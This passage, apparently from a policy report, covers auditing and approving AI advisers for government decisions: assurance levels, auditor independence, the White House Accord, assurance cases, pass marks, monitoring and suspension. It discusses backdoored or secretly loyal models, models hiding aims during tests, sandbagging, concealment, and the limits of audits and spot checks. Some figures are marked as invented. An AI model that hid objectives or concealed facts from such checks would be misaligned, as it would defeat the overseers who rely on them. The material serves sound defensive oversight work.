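| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Questions to several versions of one system, with its safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | The auditors' own tests for dangerous abilities; limited attempts to break the safeguards; interviews about reporting lines | Achievable, with early pilots done |
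| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training logs and data; records of decisions; interviews across the company | Repeating some of the company's own tests; looking for deliberate underperformance; confirming that the audited model is the one in use | Early to mid-2026, if the industry could agree methods and protect trade secrets |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to every model; the training data; internal messages about safety; any relevant member of staff | Continuous automated monitoring; extensive interpretability work; review of major decisions as the company makes them | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
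| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs of all the company's computing; physical sites at short notice | Several teams that share nothing; unannounced inspections; taking sample chips apart; rewards for whistleblowers | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The paper estimates, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading general-purpose systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Some of the co-authors work for organisations, such as Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, that could gain from a larger audit market, but the paper does spell out what auditors at each level would miss.

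At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. They could discover that a model writes working attack software, that a safeguard fails in a basic way, or that the company's documents plainly conflict with its stated policies. They would miss a training run that nobody mentioned, or staff who ignore the documented procedures. AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, and they can find careless practice, selectively reported test results, and gaps between policy and what staff do. But they assume that the samples they receive are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

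Only AAL-3 and AAL-4 are designed to detect deliberate deception by the company. AAL-3 auditors should catch most concealment, including large secret training runs, but could miss schemes involving compromised monitoring or collusion among several parties. AAL-4 borrows from arms-control verification and should withstand a determined, well-funded cheat. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that neither level was yet feasible. The dates in the table depended on large investments starting soon, so they are closer to a best case than a forecast.

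How much this matters depends on who corrupted the model. If one employee did it without management's knowledge, the company is a victim too, and AAL-2 auditors who go through its training logs have some chance of finding the training run responsible. If the chief executive ordered it, people who report to the chief executive will choose which logs the auditors see. Even at an honest company, AAL-2 auditors would get only parts of the training data, while the successful teams in Anthropic's 2025 experiment could search the data itself.

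### Auditing the wrong version

An auditor can be right about the system examined and still mislead the customer by treating that one part as if it settled the question about the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error.

The most worrying case for governments is one in which a company submits its flagship product for audit while a government uses a different version. Developers keep many versions of a model, including experimental ones, cheaper ones and ones they build for particular customers. A government agency's version may have different safeguards from the public one. Suppose a supplier maintains 40 versions and someone has altered only the foreign ministry's. Auditors who pick eight at random have a 20 per cent chance of examining the altered version, but if the supplier picks the eight, the chance may be zero. The ministry can ensure that its version is examined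 by insisting that the audit include it.

Changes made after the audit, such as new standing instructions or a relaxed filter, cause a similar problem. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding may become misleading within days or weeks. AAL-2 auditors would compare statistical patterns in the answers to confirm that the model in use is the one they examined. A supplier that offers attestation can give stronger proof.

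Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. A model that ignores hidden instructions in a chat window may follow them once the ministry connects it to an archive and an email account. A company can also protect its public service while leaving its training computers exposed. At least two leading developers have had research secrets stolen. An auditor who inspected only the login page and usage limits would report good security even if an intruder could alter the model before its release.

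To avoid such errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computers and how it makes decisions. They accept that somebody must also assess systems where people use them. Auditing the whole company makes sense for the supplier, but it leaves out the instructions the ministry writes and the documents it chooses. The ministry therefore needs a second, smaller audit of its own set-up, by someone who did not build it.

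### Which level for which decision

Beyond two general recommendations, Brundage and colleagues leave open which systems need which level. No law or standard ties the levels to government decisions either. The matching below is therefore only a proposal, based on how large and how reversible the loss would be and whether the supplier itself has a reason to deceive.

| Decision | Level it would need | Reason | Could a department get it? |
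|---|---|---|---|
| Redrafting a letter or summarising a published report | AAL-1 | Officials can check the result and correct it later | Yes |
| Extending the heart-monitoring scheme for a year | AAL-2, covering the department's own version | A wrong choice could waste £15 million and omissions are hard to spot, but the minister can reverse course | Perhaps, if the supplier agrees |
| Imposing sanctions or sentencing an offender | AAL-3 | The harm may be permanent, and someone may have a strong motive to interfere | Not as of January 2026 |
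| Writing rules for AI companies with a model from one of them | AAL-3 | The supplier gains from slanted advice | Not as of January 2026 |
| Going to war | AAL-4 | No later correction could make up for a mistake | Not as of January 2026 |

In the last three cases, no available audit would justify acting on unchecked advice. An official can still use the AI system as a source of leads, but should have someone search the evidence independently. Brundage and colleagues say that a very sceptical person would not rely even on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

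Departments could object that $1 million is far too much to pay when one briefing saves only £1,500 of staff time, but twenty ministries that share a model could split the cost at $50,000 each, and each would use the result for thousands of briefings. A stronger objection is that the levels describe confidence in an audit's conclusions, whatever those conclusions are about. The health minister would learn almost nothing about missing comparison groups from an AAL-2 audit of a company's defences against bioweapons misuse.

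### The case for an evaluator that answers to Congress

According to the Foundation for American Innovation, every institution now in a position to evaluate leading models for the US government is part of the executive branch. The foundation argues that these institutions have good reason to check models for loyalty to a developer or a foreign state, but no such reason to check for loyalty to the executive itself.

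The executive also has great power over the companies. Besides the cheap government-wide deals, the Pentagon signed agreements in 2025 with four leading developers, each worth up to $200 million. The Commerce Department decides on export licences for the chips that developers need, and the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce competition law. The foundation's argument doesn't require anyone to order a secret loyalty, because companies that depend on a regulator learn to guess what it would like. As a precedent for open pressure, the foundation cites the Biden administration's effort to make social media platforms remove posts about the pandemic. Two courts found that this probably amounted to unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

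The foundation wants Congress to create an evaluator inside the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, or in a new body with similar protection from the president. The evaluator would have a legal right to test the models that government offices use, including ordinary commercial ones. It would report to Congress and publish what it could. Independent researchers could start testing the commercial products now, since most congressional offices already use them.

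The argument about incentives is strong, although the foundation cites no administration that has planted a loyalty in a model. The White House's AI task force shows how the roles overlap. The director of national intelligence and the FTC chairman head it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Another vice chair is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who warned that Anthropic could disable its model during a military operation. The people who discuss safety checks with the developers therefore include a competition-law enforcer and an official from a major customer.

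A congressional evaluator would also have weaknesses. One party can control both Congress and the presidency, and congressional leaders might also want a model that favoured them. The foundation warns that the access needed to check a model can also be used to shape it, and that applies to the GAO as much as to the Pentagon. It also suggests developers would welcome outside checks, because they could truthfully tell an official who wanted a secret bias that evaluators would detect it. But the evidence on audits doesn't justify that confidence, since the investigator in *AuditBench* usually missed the best-hidden behaviours.

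In countries where the government normally controls parliament, having the auditor report to the legislature offers less protection. An audit office would probably offer more if ministers couldn't dismiss its head or cut its budget. Countries that buy American models have another reason to want their own evaluator, since US agencies have little incentive to search those models for a loyalty to the United States.

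### What the US and UK institutes can see

Government institutes have experience that a new evaluator would lack. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then fixed them. These institutes aren't funded by fees from the companies they examine, and they can draw on classified knowledge of how foreign services operate. But they may not be able to share what they find. The Foundation for American Innovation says that the US executive's evaluations are classified, so a department or a court could struggle to learn whether the evaluators had examined the version it uses.

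Their access still depends largely on the developers' consent. An executive order of June 2026 set up a 30-day window in which US national security agencies can examine the models with the strongest cyber abilities. Companies may decline to take part, and the order gives the government no power to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes the order as a continuation of the voluntary testing that the Biden White House secured in 2023, with a new focus on cybersecurity and national security.

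An earlier draft of the order proposed 90 days. President Trump put off signing it after the industry objected, according to PPC Land, which cites a consultant. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the final order. Thirty days is about long enough for an AAL-1 audit but too short for AAL-2. An agency that spends that time testing a model's hacking skills will have little left to check whether the model slants policy advice.

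Better tools could ease developers' fear of leaks, which is one obstacle to access. In a secure evaluation environment, evaluators can probe a model without being able to copy it, and the developer can't see the tests and train its next model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried one such system, PySyft, on protected areas of NVIDIA chips.

### Auditors whom the company pays

A private auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement, see trade secrets and hire specialists, but the company being audited usually pays for the work, so an auditor that reports bad news may lose the client. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that careful auditors need protection from competitors who undercut them by doing less. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a three-week audit costs $300,000 and a six-month audit costs $1 million or more. A developer could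 choose either and use the label "independently audited" afterward.

Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they audit, and their profession has developed some safeguards. Desai (2026) draws on that experience in *Schellman CEO*. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from more demand for it, but the risks Desai describes are familiar from other kinds of audit. A firm that helped to design a company's controls should not then judge them. A client can limit the audit to the parts that will look good, and readers may mistake the favourable report for a judgement on the whole. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties before they start, work to defined criteria, state what they left out and submit to review by an independent body.

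Brundage and colleagues would add waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. For example, all large developers could pay into a fund, and an outside body could assign the auditors. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an audit firm's accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies.

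The word "audit" can mislead. Accountants distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some professions would not call an AAL-1 engagement an audit. They also borrow financial auditing's distinction between error and fraud. Auditors working at the lower assurance levels may find honest mistakes but are much less likely to find deliberate deception.

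AI assurance needs people who understand models and people who understand records and controls, and few firms have both. Desai mentions an accountants' body and an AI assurance company that are trying to combine the two. They now offer a standard examination of a firm's controls together with technical tests of its AI agents, which they repeat every quarter.

### The industry's own view

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, accepts outside assessment but not as a substitute for the companies' own work. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) argues that internal teams know their systems best, that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that results are hard to compare because there are no common technical standards. It says developers should bring in outsiders at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals".

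Much of this is true. An outsider with three weeks will understand a model less well than an engineer who has worked on it for a year. But under the forum's approach, the developer would decide when the assessors arrive and how much they see, and a developer with something to hide would use that control to hide it. The approach can probably improve an honest company's work, but it gives customers little protection from a dishonest one.

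The forum divides assessments into three kinds, and the distinction helps a department interpret a supplier's report. In a confirmation, outsiders check the company's own tests, perhaps by repeating some of them, which can reveal scoring mistakes or results that depend on small changes of wording. In a robustness assessment, outsiders use their own methods. In supplementation, the company uses outsiders as extra experts. A supplier could mention outside involvement after any of these, but only a robustness assessment lets outsiders ask questions that the company didn't think of or preferred to avoid.

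Each possible auditor has at least one result that it would find unwelcome:

| Auditor | Main advantage | Loyalty it has least reason to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | Knows the model and the records | To the company's leaders |
| A private firm that the company pays | Can see trade secrets under contract | To the company |
| An institute under the executive | Classified knowledge and no fees from developers | To the president or ministers |
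| An evaluator under the legislature | Independence from the executive | To the legislature's leaders |

For a serious decision, a government would do better with two auditors of different types than with two private firms. Both should examine the same version of the AI system and report separately.

### The White House Accord

The largest current experiment in outside audit began on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection that each company that trains and deploys leading models should have: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls,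 an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

The September text had no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that on 3 December the companies agreed on some dates with the task force.

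| What each company promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards that the controls must meet | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (an aim, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

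The auditors have no deadline, and none of the five commitments is to publish their findings. The order of the dates is also awkward, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards the auditor would judge it against. If the auditor starts on 31 December and the board committee meets on 31 January, the committee will have at most a month's work to read, which suggests AAL-1 or lower.

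The controls should monitor models' abilities and alignment, with cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats named as risks, and should prevent models from breaking into computer systems. The White House describes monitoring alignment "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. That is a sensible priority after a year in which several companies' models broke into outside systems. "Alignment" is broad enough for an ambitious auditor to look for planted loyalties as well, but the stated concerns don't include slanted advice or versions made for governments, so a department should not treat "audited under the Accord" as evidence about either.

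Desai's main complaint is that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both comply with audits of very different quality. Supporters can reply that these companies had largely judged their own technology until now, and that a voluntary start may show which standards are workable. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to discuss standards, and the accord acknowledges that governments may eventually write its measures into law. The December deadlines should at least give customers something to ask for, starting with the auditor's name and the scope of the work.

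### Instructions for an auditor

Suppose the foreign ministry's supplier accepts an AAL-2 audit. "Is the model loyal?" would be a poor instruction, since nobody can yet establish that it has no hidden objective. The ministry should break the question into claims that records, interviews and tests can support or refute, such as these:

- Two named people approved every fine-tuning run on the ministry's version, and the log of runs is complete.
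- Nobody outside a listed group could add training data or edit the supplier's standing instructions.
- The supplier has never built a version that treats the sanctioned state differently, for any customer.

The auditors should examine the ministry's own version and several others that they choose at random. They should see all the fine-tuning data for the ministry's version, rather than the samples usual at AAL-2, because that dataset is small and the easiest for an insider to tamper with. They should interview the engineers without managers in the room. They should also tell the ministry who is paying them and what other work they have done for the supplier.

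The supplier should have a chance to correct factual mistakes in the draft, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, but no say over the conclusions. If the supplier refuses to show the auditors something, the report should record what they asked for and the reason the supplier gave. Otherwise the ministry can't tell whether the auditors searched a set of records and found nothing, or never saw them.

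## Approving, monitoring and withdrawing reliance

The official who must decide whether anyone may rely on the system receives the auditor's report, the file checks, the test results and the reviewers' catch rates, which may conflict. An *assurance case* combines them in a structured argument that links a main claim to sub-claims and the evidence for each. A good one also records the doubts that could defeat each sub-claim.

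### From nuclear plants to AI models

Engineers developed safety cases to argue that dangerous machinery was acceptably safe. The British nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). British law requires safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations.

The main claim might be that a nuclear plant is acceptably safe to run for the next ten years. One sub-claim might be that the reactor stays cool if a pump fails, with test records for the backup pump as evidence. The engineers must explain why those records support the sub-claim. Someone else then looks for a *defeater*, a fact that would undermine the sub-claim, such as a shared power supply whose failure could stop both pumps at once.

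AI developers began to adopt safety cases around 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute has published templates for particular arguments, such as that a model lacks the ability to help with a cyberattack. Customers have benefited little so far. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers don't give customers a safety case for the model as a component. A department has to build its own from whatever the supplier discloses.

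### One-sided cases and how to correct them

A team that has to argue for approval tends to collect evidence in favour. Safety engineers call it "paper safety" when safety cases just rubber-stamp a system. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases are bad for clear thinking and that developers should focus on gathering evidence.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout a system's life. They blame the weakness on how AI researchers have used the method. These researchers often start a safety case when the model is finished, and argue that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also test, but they rely on decisions they made throughout development. A department that starts its case before signing a contract can also still insist on seeing the fine-tuning records.

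Another proposed remedy is a "risk case", in which somebody argues that the system is dangerous, for reviewers to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. That history doesn't settle whether risk cases would help with advisory systems, where an attacker may be trying to make the evidence look favourable. Having one named person write the best argument for refusing approval takes a few days and seems worth the time.

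Barrett and colleagues use a method called Assurance 2.0 to build the opposing argument into the case itself. Case writers set out a positive view, a negative view that lists the defeaters, and the risk that remains. Barrett and colleagues also want them to list the simplifications in the argument and defend each one as true enough for this decision.

Deadlines limit the time for scrutiny, and an AI system can produce a coherent assurance case that nobody in the department understands. Barrett and colleagues propose that the decision-maker sign a short statement that they understand the decision well enough to make it, and back it up by explaining, reasoning about, predicting, challenging and revising the argument. The statement includes a register of what the signer does not understand and whether it matters. An examiner might ask which parts of the case would fail if the supplier replaced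 the model. The researchers devised such tests for a fictional robotics company, but nobody has taken them yet, so there is no evidence that they distinguish officials who understand a case from those who have only read it.

### A case for a sanctions adviser

Suppose a cabinet office wants an AI adviser to compare options for sanctions against a neighbouring state and to identify the legal basis for each. "The adviser is trustworthy" would be impossible to support. The office starts with a narrower claim:

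> Version 7.3, as configured on 1 September, is adequate for comparing sanctions options and identifying their legal basis, as one input to the sanctions committee, until 28 February.

As worded, the approval doesn't cover version 7.4, a trade negotiation, a decision that rests on the adviser alone, or any use in March. All the results below are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that remains |
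|---|---|---|
| Identity: the committee's staff are using the approved system | File hashes and the server's attestation match every day | Nobody hashes the web pages that the adviser reads |
| Integrity: nobody has tampered with the model | Two people approved each fine-tuning run; the supplier signed the files | The supplier wrote the records, and a capable state could probably get into its computers |
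| Hidden objectives: the model has no undisclosed aim that affects this advice | 3,000 clean test answers; the auditors identified four of five planted loyalties in trial models | An untested trigger, or a loyalty hidden better than the trial ones |
| Slant: the adviser treats both countries' evidence alike | In 200 pairs of briefings with the names swapped, omission rates differ by two percentage points | Evidence that is missing from both briefings in a pair |
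| Legal sources: each authority exists, is in force and supports the point | A lawyer checks every citation and searches for contrary authority | The lawyer may miss the same judgment as the adviser |
| Human review: reviewers catch serious faults | They caught 76 of 80 planted false statements and 52 of 80 planted omissions | About a third of omissions get through |
| Audit: outsiders examined this version | A report at AAL-2, the second of four assurance levels | Auditors at that level assume that the supplier isn't deceiving them |

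The case also has to explain why each piece of evidence is enough to support its claim. Feakins and colleagues found a published AI safety case that skips this step, placing evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. The cabinet office would make the same mistake if it put "hashes match" under "nobody has tampered with the model", because matching hashes don't show whether anyone tampered with the model before the supplier signed the files.

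Small doubts also add up. If the office were 95 per cent sure of each of the seven sub-claims and they could fail independently, the chance that all seven were true would be

0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70

An approving official who reads seven reassuring paragraphs may not notice the 30 per cent chance that at least one is false.

### The sub-claim that stays open

The office could reduce most of the doubts in the table by saving the web pages, testing more pairs of briefings or hiring a second lawyer. Additional clean answers in tests would do much less to reduce doubt about the sub-claim on hidden objectives, because a model that conceals an aim during tests leaves the same record as a model with no hidden aim.

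In *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, a memo from Apollo Research for US defence and intelligence agencies, Pistillo and Stix (2025) acknowledge that they know of no test that can guarantee a model will behave as intended. They compare testing to a background check, which can turn up reasons to distrust a candidate but can't prove loyalty.

Seth and Sankarapu call assurance "fragile" when an independent party can't reproduce the check, or when the evidence is of the wrong kind for the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. By their classification, the cabinet office's test answers can support the claim that slant stays within a limit, but not the claim that the AI has no hidden objective. The office should therefore mark the hidden-objective claim "open" in the assurance case rather than "low risk", which would imply support that the tests can't provide.

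It then has to change the approval so that the main claim no longer depends on the open sub-claim. The office adds four restrictions:

- The adviser lists and compares options but doesn't rank them or recommend one. Staff write their own list first, because an adviser can steer a decision by leaving an option out.
- An analyst who hasn't seen the adviser's briefing looks for the best evidence for and against each option, using at least one archive that the adviser can't reach.
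- No fact or legal argument goes to the committee on the adviser's word alone. A named official vouches for each one.
- The committee starts with a measure that lapses after 90 days unless it votes again, such as a temporary freeze on a few accounts, before it considers a full trade ban.

Serious harm now requires several failures together. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a hidden loyalty affects this decision, a 40 per cent chance that the analyst misses what the adviser left out, and a 20 per cent chance that the first step does lasting damage before the committee can reverse it. The combined risk is

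0.05 × 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.004

or 1 in 250. The figures are guesses, and multiplying them is valid only if each later figure still holds when the earlier failures have happened. If the attacker also removed the key report from the analyst's archive, the analyst would almost certainly miss it and the risk would rise to about 1 in 100.

The restrictions use up much of the time the adviser saves. The main remaining benefit is the chance that it finds an option or document the staff overlooked, which may be worth having for a sanctions decision. An office that mainly wants to save staff time should use the adviser for less serious work.

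### Pass marks before results

The office should decide what counts as a pass before it sees any results. Suppose an inadequate system has a 20 per cent chance of passing any one of five unrelated measures by luck. Its chance of approval is 20 per cent if the office names one measure in advance, but 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵) if the office can pick the measure with the best result afterwards.

Pistillo and Stix recommend that agencies write down acceptable failure rates before testing, together with the number of tests, the time and resources for them and the access that the testers will have. They offer a template with blanks: in so many thousand hours of testing, by people with stated experience and access, the team should find no more than a set number of instances of a named behaviour. The cabinet office could write its own version:

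- No invented authority in 300 citations. Even a perfect score leaves a true rate of up to 1 per cent possible.
- Reviewers catch at least 72 of 80 planted false statements and 48 of 80 planted omissions.
- Across 200 pairs of briefings, the adviser leaves out key evidence no more than five percentage points more often for one country than for the other.
- The adviser never hides a document or lies about its searches without prompting.

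Pistillo and Stix say the last pass mark, a failure rate of zero, may suit the most serious uses. They add that the circumstances of a failure matter as well as the rate. An agency might tolerate some concealment from a model that testers had given a harmful goal and pushed hard to pursue it, but none from a model that concealed things unprompted.

They also admit that nobody can yet name a precise safe rate of deception. A pass mark can identify clearly intolerable results, but a result that barely passes proves little. The cabinet office's pass mark for omissions has this weakness, since reviewers could miss two in five omissions and still pass. The office can defend the figure only because the analyst's search doesn't depend on those reviewers.

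Pass marks have more force in a contract. Pistillo and Stix suggest that US defence agencies include them in agreements for prototypes, and refuse the follow-on production contract if the model fails. They also want strict tests because models that companies build specially for classified work will probably never reach the public, so outside researchers won't be able to find their faults.

### From past decisions to live ones

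Pistillo and Stix would start with controlled tests, then move to realistic settings with unclassified material and little at stake, and only gradually to serious work. The cabinet office could use these stages:

| Stage | What the adviser does | What allows the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Past decisions | Lists options for thirty old cases whose files the staff know well | It meets every pass mark |
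| Low stakes | Summarises published sanctions rules for internal use | Three months without a serious unexplained fault |
| Reversible decisions | Lists options for renewing existing measures for 90 days | The analyst's independent searches find no pattern of omissions |
| New sanctions | Lists options as one input, under the four restrictions | Nothing: the approval expires on 28 February |

If something worrying happens at a later stage, the adviser goes back to controlled testing. Testers can save the conversation at the point where the adviser misbehaved and rerun it thousands of times to see what else it might have done. The adviser's version has to stay the same throughout, or results from earlier stages lose much of their value.

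Staging is good at revealing ordinary errors and tired reviewers, and it limits the damage while people learn. It protects much less well against sabotage. A loyalty that appears only when new sanctions are under discussion would stay hidden through months of routine work, and a good record might make staff less careful just as the stakes rise. The old cases help because they include real sanctions decisions, but a model that recognises a well-known case may treat it as a test.

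### The promised US intelligence standard

The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan called for a standard on AI assurance for the US intelligence agencies, to come under Intelligence Community Directive 505, their general directive on AI. The directive dates from January 2025, according to *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies.

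No such standard seems to be public. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* reported in March 2026 that the office was still developing a policy framework and accompanying standards to speed up the use of AI in cybersecurity and other tools. In April, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* officially listed no standard under Directive 505, though it listed one under the directive on sourcing. A notice on the list said the agencies' policies were under review. *SI Ethics*, the agencies' public page on AI, offers ethical principles, a governance framework and interim guidance on acquiring and using foundation models. A classified or unlisted standard could exist, but a supplier, a court or an allied government couldn't cite it.

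A statute reproduced in Congress.wiki's *USC 50 3334m* allows the intelligence director's AI policies to specify when agencies should retrain or retire a model, how auditors should examine it and what documents they receive, and when agencies should test it for vulnerability to attacks on its integrity. These are the right subjects for an assurance standard, but someone still has to decide what results a model needs to pass.

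The June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security makes assurance one of four pillars, alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) expects these pillars to become contract requirements. The memorandum also rescinded its Biden-era predecessor. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the US privacy group EPIC, objects that the new memorandum dropped the earlier minimum practices for managing risk without an equivalent replacement.

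Other parts of the system are unfinished or unpublished. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing leading models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* recommended that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer define roles in the department's forum for resolving problems with responsible use. Agencies that want pass marks probably have to write their own for now.

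### What normal looks like

*Beyond the Questionnaire* (Chakraborty, 2026) points out that the UK government's assurance tools mostly apply before a system goes live. It proposes a formal handover at launch, when the department records how the system behaves in its first weeks, sets limits for each measure and agrees who gets the alert when a measure goes outside them. In one example, a tool that routes letters to caseworkers starts sending a previously rare kind of letter to the wrong people after a policy change. A team that knows the normal pattern can notice this, and would pass the lesson to other departments. Nobody has yet evaluated the proposal.

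As a baseline, the cabinet office could record how many options a typical briefing contains, which countries its sources come from, and how often the analyst finds something missing. If briefings normally contain five to eight options and suddenly contain three, somebody should ask why. But a baseline only helps the office detect changes. If a saboteur corrupted the adviser before launch, the baseline will include the corrupted behaviour.

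Spot checks can find faults that were there from the start, although they are slow. If the office re-examines a share *s* of briefings, and each check finds a fault with probability *d*, the average number of faulty briefings up to the first one caught is

1 ÷ (s × d)

If spot checks cover one briefing in ten and find 60 per cent of the faults in those briefings, about 17 faulty briefings will be issued, on average, for each one caught. An attacker who needs to corrupt only two briefings in a year would have an 88 per cent chance of escaping detection. Spot checks are therefore adequate for routine summaries, but every briefing on new sanctions needs its own independent search.

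### Expiry and suspension

An expiry date on an approval makes the office review old evidence. Six months is a reasonable maximum for a serious use, because attack methods and suppliers' models can change substantially in that time. Access should end automatically when the approval expires. Renewal should require an updated case, since a busy official may otherwise sign an extension without much thought.

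Some events should end or limit reliance sooner. The Cipher Brief's *Before the IC Trusts AI, It Needs to Prove It Can Assure It*, an opinion article on intelligence work, calls for clear thresholds for pausing, updating, restricting or removing a tool. For the sanctions adviser, they might be:

| Trigger | Immediate step | What allows use to resume |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier or the office changes the model, instructions, sources or tools | Keep the approved version running and the new one out of use | New tests of everything the change could affect, and a fresh signature |
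| A hash or attestation doesn't match | Stop all use and preserve the server | An explanation, and a clean installation |
| An incident here or at another customer | Stop use in live decisions and save the logs | Evidence that the cause doesn't apply or that somebody has fixed it |
| Researchers publish a new attack | Disconnect the sources or tools that it exploits | The attack fails against this system |
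| A spot check finds that a briefing left out material evidence | Stop use on that subject and re-examine the last twenty briefings | The office finds the cause, and the adviser passes on new cases |

Any duty officer should have the authority to suspend the AI adviser, but only the official who signed the approval should be able to restore it. An unnecessary suspension usually adds some hours of work, while keeping the adviser in use when it should be suspended could do much more harm. The office also needs to agree on the triggers for suspension before launch, because once ministers depend on the briefings, people will find reasons to call a failed check an exception.

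### Records for courts and legislatures

A log of the adviser's prompts, retrieved documents and answers does not show what anyone did with the advice. For each decision, an official should also record which points somebody checked, which the committee relied on without checking, what other sources the committee used and who decided. Without a note of the unchecked points, nobody can later tell whether the decision depended on the adviser. The office should keep these records for as long as anyone can challenge or reverse the decision, which for sanctions may be many years.

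A company on the sanctions list may ask a court to review how it was put there. The dossier that Caputo proposes for the official record would identify the system the government used and describe how officials had evaluated it. To review the decision, the judge would also need the prompts and answers about the company and the record of who checked them.

Under full publication, ministers would ask fewer honest questions, and a foreign government could learn a great deal from the ones they did ask. A workable compromise is to publish only the system's name, version, purpose and expiry date. A security-cleared legislative committee would receive the whole assurance case, including its unresolved doubts, and a court would see whatever is relevant to the decision before it, in a closed hearing if necessary.

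Agencies don't always comply with disclosure rules. The US Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards, according to *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026). A legislature could make approval of an AI use invalid unless the use is listed in the public register.

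### Tracing decisions after a compromise

Suppose the supplier discovers in November that version 7.3 omits evidence of sanctions evasion whenever a briefing mentions a certain shipping company. The cabinet office suspends the adviser and searches its logs for that version's hash. It finds 400 briefings, of which 150 informed a decision, and 30 of those 150 mention the company.

An analyst who hasn't read the briefings reviews the files for all thirty decisions and asks whether the missing evidence would have changed each outcome. Rerunning the old prompts on a clean model is a useful first check, but answers vary from run to run, so a different answer alone doesn't prove that the original was corrupt.

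The office should look beyond those thirty briefings, because whoever planted one trigger may have planted others. It can re-examine 60 of the remaining 120 at random. If five of the 120 were faulty, a random 60 would include none of them only about 3 per cent of the time. A clean result would make five or more faulty briefings unlikely, provided the analyst can recognise a fault. The office should re-examine every irreversible decision, whatever it finds in the sample.

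A decision based on a bad briefing can still be sound. If independent evidence supports the measure, the committee can confirm it and record why. If not, it should lift the measure and tell the people affected, along with any court that relied on the briefing. Some harm will be permanent, such as the bankruptcy of a company that couldn't access its accounts.

Staff also have to find copies of the affected text. Officials paste paragraphs from briefings into speeches, letters to allies and later briefings, many of which end up in the archive. Even a replacement adviser without the original fault could retrieve these documents and repeat the omission, so the office should label or remove every affected one before it connects a new adviser to the archive.

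### Deciding without the adviser

An office that can't manage without an AI system will hesitate to suspend it. The office may also lose the system for reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice. According to Crowell & Moring, the June 2026 memorandum requires US agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with administration policy.

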